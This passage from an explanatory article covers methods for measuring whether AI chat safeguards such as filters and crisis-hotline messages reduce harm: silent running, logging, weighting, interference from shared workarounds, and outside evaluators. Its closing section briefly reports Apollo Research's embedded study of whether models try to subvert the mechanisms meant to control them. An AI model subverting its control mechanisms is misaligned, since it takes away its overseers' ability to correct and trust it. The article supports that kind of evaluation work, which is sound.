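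The design also fails if people can aim for a score just below the threshold, and a pile-up of messages there would be a warning sign. It uses only a small part of the data. In one study of comment deletion, 412 million comments yielded about 191,000 usable short threads. A company can study a wider range of scores by randomising the threshold itself, much as Bing did with the minimum score for advertisements. People with the highest scores would always get the filter, which answers much of the ethical objection.

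### Running a filter silently

Before launch, a company can run its filter silently, logging what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Reviewers can then check how many of those conversations were harmful and how many were innocent. If the filter would have acted in 3 of the 12 harmful conversations per 10,000, and blocking always works, the harm rate would fall to 9 per 10,000.

Like replay, silent running doesn't measure how people react to the filter, because they don't know it is there. If half of the people who are blocked reword their request and get an answer, the rate falls only to 10.5. A visible filter may also deter people or drive them away. Silent running also leaves everyone without the filter's protection while it lasts.

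Advertising companies face the same gap. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs new ranking models in this way and uses a statistical model to predict whether people would have clicked on the advertisements those models chose. The prediction is least reliable for choices the existing system would rarely or never make. The paper therefore proposes measuring the share of such choices and testing a new model in a live experiment if that share is too high. A filter that replaces answers with a message no user has seen before would fail this test completely.

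Silent running is more useful inside a randomised experiment. The company runs the filter silently for the group without the safeguard, so it knows which conversations the filter would have affected. Suppose the filter acts, or would act, in 100 of every 10,000 conversations. Of those 100, 3 are harmful without the filter and an average of 1.8 are harmful with it. The other 9,900 include 9 harmful conversations in both groups, so the overall rates are again 12 and 10.8 per 10,000. Comparing only the affected conversations removes the noise from those 9, so the company needs about 255,000 conversations per group instead of 1.24 million.

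This works only for the first time the filter acts, or would have acted, on each account. After that, only one group has encountered the filter, so the safeguard itself partly determines which later conversations set it off. The company should keep following each account for a while afterwards to detect people who try again the next day.

### What should the log contain?

Better records can't create a comparison that never took place, but poor ones can ruin an experiment. For each conversation, or for a large random sample, a company should record:

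- the versions of the model, system prompt and safeguard that handled it
- the filter's score and the threshold at that moment
- whether the safeguard actually acted, as well as whether the settings say it was on
- the probability that this conversation would have the safeguard

The lab should also record the exact time of every launch and every change to the detector. These times would have helped with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier, which a record of the settings alone might not reveal.

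The company can keep the measured harm rate comparable over time by using one detector, which it never updates, to grade a random sample of each month's conversations. If it deletes conversations after a fixed period, it can grade the sample first and keep the grades. The detector will slowly become less accurate as users phrase things in new ways, so human reviewers should still label some of the sample each month.

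The assignment probability is the least familiar item and may be the most valuable. Suppose the invented service drafts two replies to each troubling message, one with a crisis hotline and one without, and chooses between them partly at random. It picks the hotline reply 80 per cent of the time for people in crisis and 20 per cent for others. Half of these messages come from people in crisis. The hotline cuts everyone's risk by 10 per cent.

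| | Harm rate without hotline | Harm rate with hotline |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 220 | 198 |
| Others | 20 | 18 |
| Raw average in the log | 60 | 162 |
| Average weighted by 1/probability | 120 | 108 |

In the raw averages, the hotline appears to nearly triple harm, because people in crisis see it more often. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by using the recorded probability of showing the hotline, either 80 or 20 per cent, so the analyst doesn't have to know who was in crisis.

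Athey, Imbens and Ji extend this idea to systems that weren't set up as experiments. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same message could have produced a different reply. They propose logging one reply that the user could have received but didn't, along with its probability relative to the reply the user saw. An analyst can then estimate the effect of a feature such as friendliness, even if unrecorded characteristics of users influence which replies the system considers. Some providers already return the probabilities of a model's words, and a second request supplies the alternative reply. Where probabilities aren't available, the analyst can draw several more replies and count how many have the feature.

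The estimate is for the feature as the model naturally produces it. If replies with a hotline also tend to be warmer, the estimate includes the effect of the warmth, so adding a hotline to every reply might do less. The method also needs random variation in how the system responds to the same message, so it can't estimate the effect of a filter that blocks a given message every time. Athey and colleagues discuss outcomes such as engagement, so applying the method to harm is an extension, and it would need very large samples.

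Companies often can't supply these probabilities afterwards. Malmir and colleagues explain that several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules together decide which advertisement a person sees, and that later steps such as caching go unrecorded. A chat service with a router, several filters and a capacity limit could easily have the same problem. Their workaround is to train a classifier to estimate how much more or less often a new system would make each choice than the old one did, then weight the logged data by those ratios. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a given advertisement whichever system chose it. The method is reasonable for shortlisting candidates for an experiment, but users' hidden intent would violate the assumption for a safeguard.

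### When users share workarounds

Random assignment removes confounding, but the usual comparison also assumes that giving one user the safeguard doesn't affect harm among other users. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Suppose the harm rate is 12 per 10,000 without the filter and 10.8 among the 5 per cent of users who have it in a pilot. After a full launch, many more people want a way around the filter, someone posts one, and the rate settles at 11.6. The pilot's estimate of a reduction of 1.2 per 10,000 was correct for the pilot, but the full launch achieves a reduction of only 0.4.

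Interference can also exaggerate the measured effect during the experiment. If people with the filter borrow accounts from friends without it, some harm moves from the filtered group to the unfiltered group. Each harmful conversation that moves then counts twice in the comparison, as a reduction in the filtered group and an increase in the unfiltered group.

The company wants to know how harm with the safeguard on for everyone compares with harm with it off for everyone. Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding*, estimate effects of this kind from observational records, even with some forms of hidden confounding. But their method requires knowing who can influence whom. That may be feasible for neighbouring counties in a vaccination study, but a chat company can't see who swaps tips on other websites.

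An experiment that randomises individuals rarely shows what would happen if everyone had the filter. If each person has 20 friends and half of all users have the filter, only about one person in a million has 20 friends with it. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) examines this problem in simulated ride-hailing data, where bonuses for drivers in one zone draw them away from neighbouring zones. Even after six months of simulated experiments, the records allowed direct estimates for only 17 to 19 per cent of the plans being considered. The paper extrapolates to the rest and widens the margin of error, but warns that spillovers missing from the model can invalidate the protection this gives.

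A cluster design randomises whole clusters of people who are likely to talk to each other, such as everyone in a country or everyone who uses a particular language. It needs a much larger experiment. If regions have 100,000 conversations each and their underlying harm rates typically differ from the average by 3.5 per 10,000, the correlation between two conversations in the same region is only about 0.0001. Even so, by the formula for repeat users, the required sample is 11 times larger, so the company would need about 14 million conversations from some 140 regions in each experimental group. Adjusting for each region's earlier harm rate would reduce this. Clusters also don't help much if workarounds spread worldwide within a day.

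A lab could turn the safeguard on and off for everyone in a place during randomly chosen periods, which is often called a switchback design. This suits a safeguard whose effects end when it is switched off, such as rerouting to a more careful model, but not a filter that people learn to evade, because they will remember the workaround during the next period. People who left in anger may also not come back. Kim and colleagues note that effects within a half-hour slot differ from those of a lasting change. A lab would learn more about evasion by observing a few large clusters for months than by using many short periods.

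### Could outsiders check the result?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the six evaluators have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories, including customer data.

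Accenture, a consulting firm, will also test safeguards at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.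 None of this work covers the effect of a filter or a hotline message on ChatGPT's users.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people. This access matters for causal estimates because conversations between engineers may be the only record of why a safeguard launched on a particular day or what other change went out with it.

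METR's team at Anthropic is best placed to check an estimate of a safeguard's effect, if it can see the assignment records and a sample of graded conversations. Neither METR nor Anthropic has announced access for that purpose. Access alone wouldn't be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

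A randomised experiment would be much easier for the evaluators to check than a before-and-after comparison. They could start by counting the accounts in each group. If the company meant to split them evenly but reports 500,000 with the safeguard and 505,000 without, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is less than one in a million, so something has gone wrong with the assignment or the records. The evaluators could then regrade a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which had the safeguard. The company could also publish the number of accounts, conversations and harmful conversations in each group, so that anyone could recalculate the harm rates and the difference between them without seeing any user's conversations.
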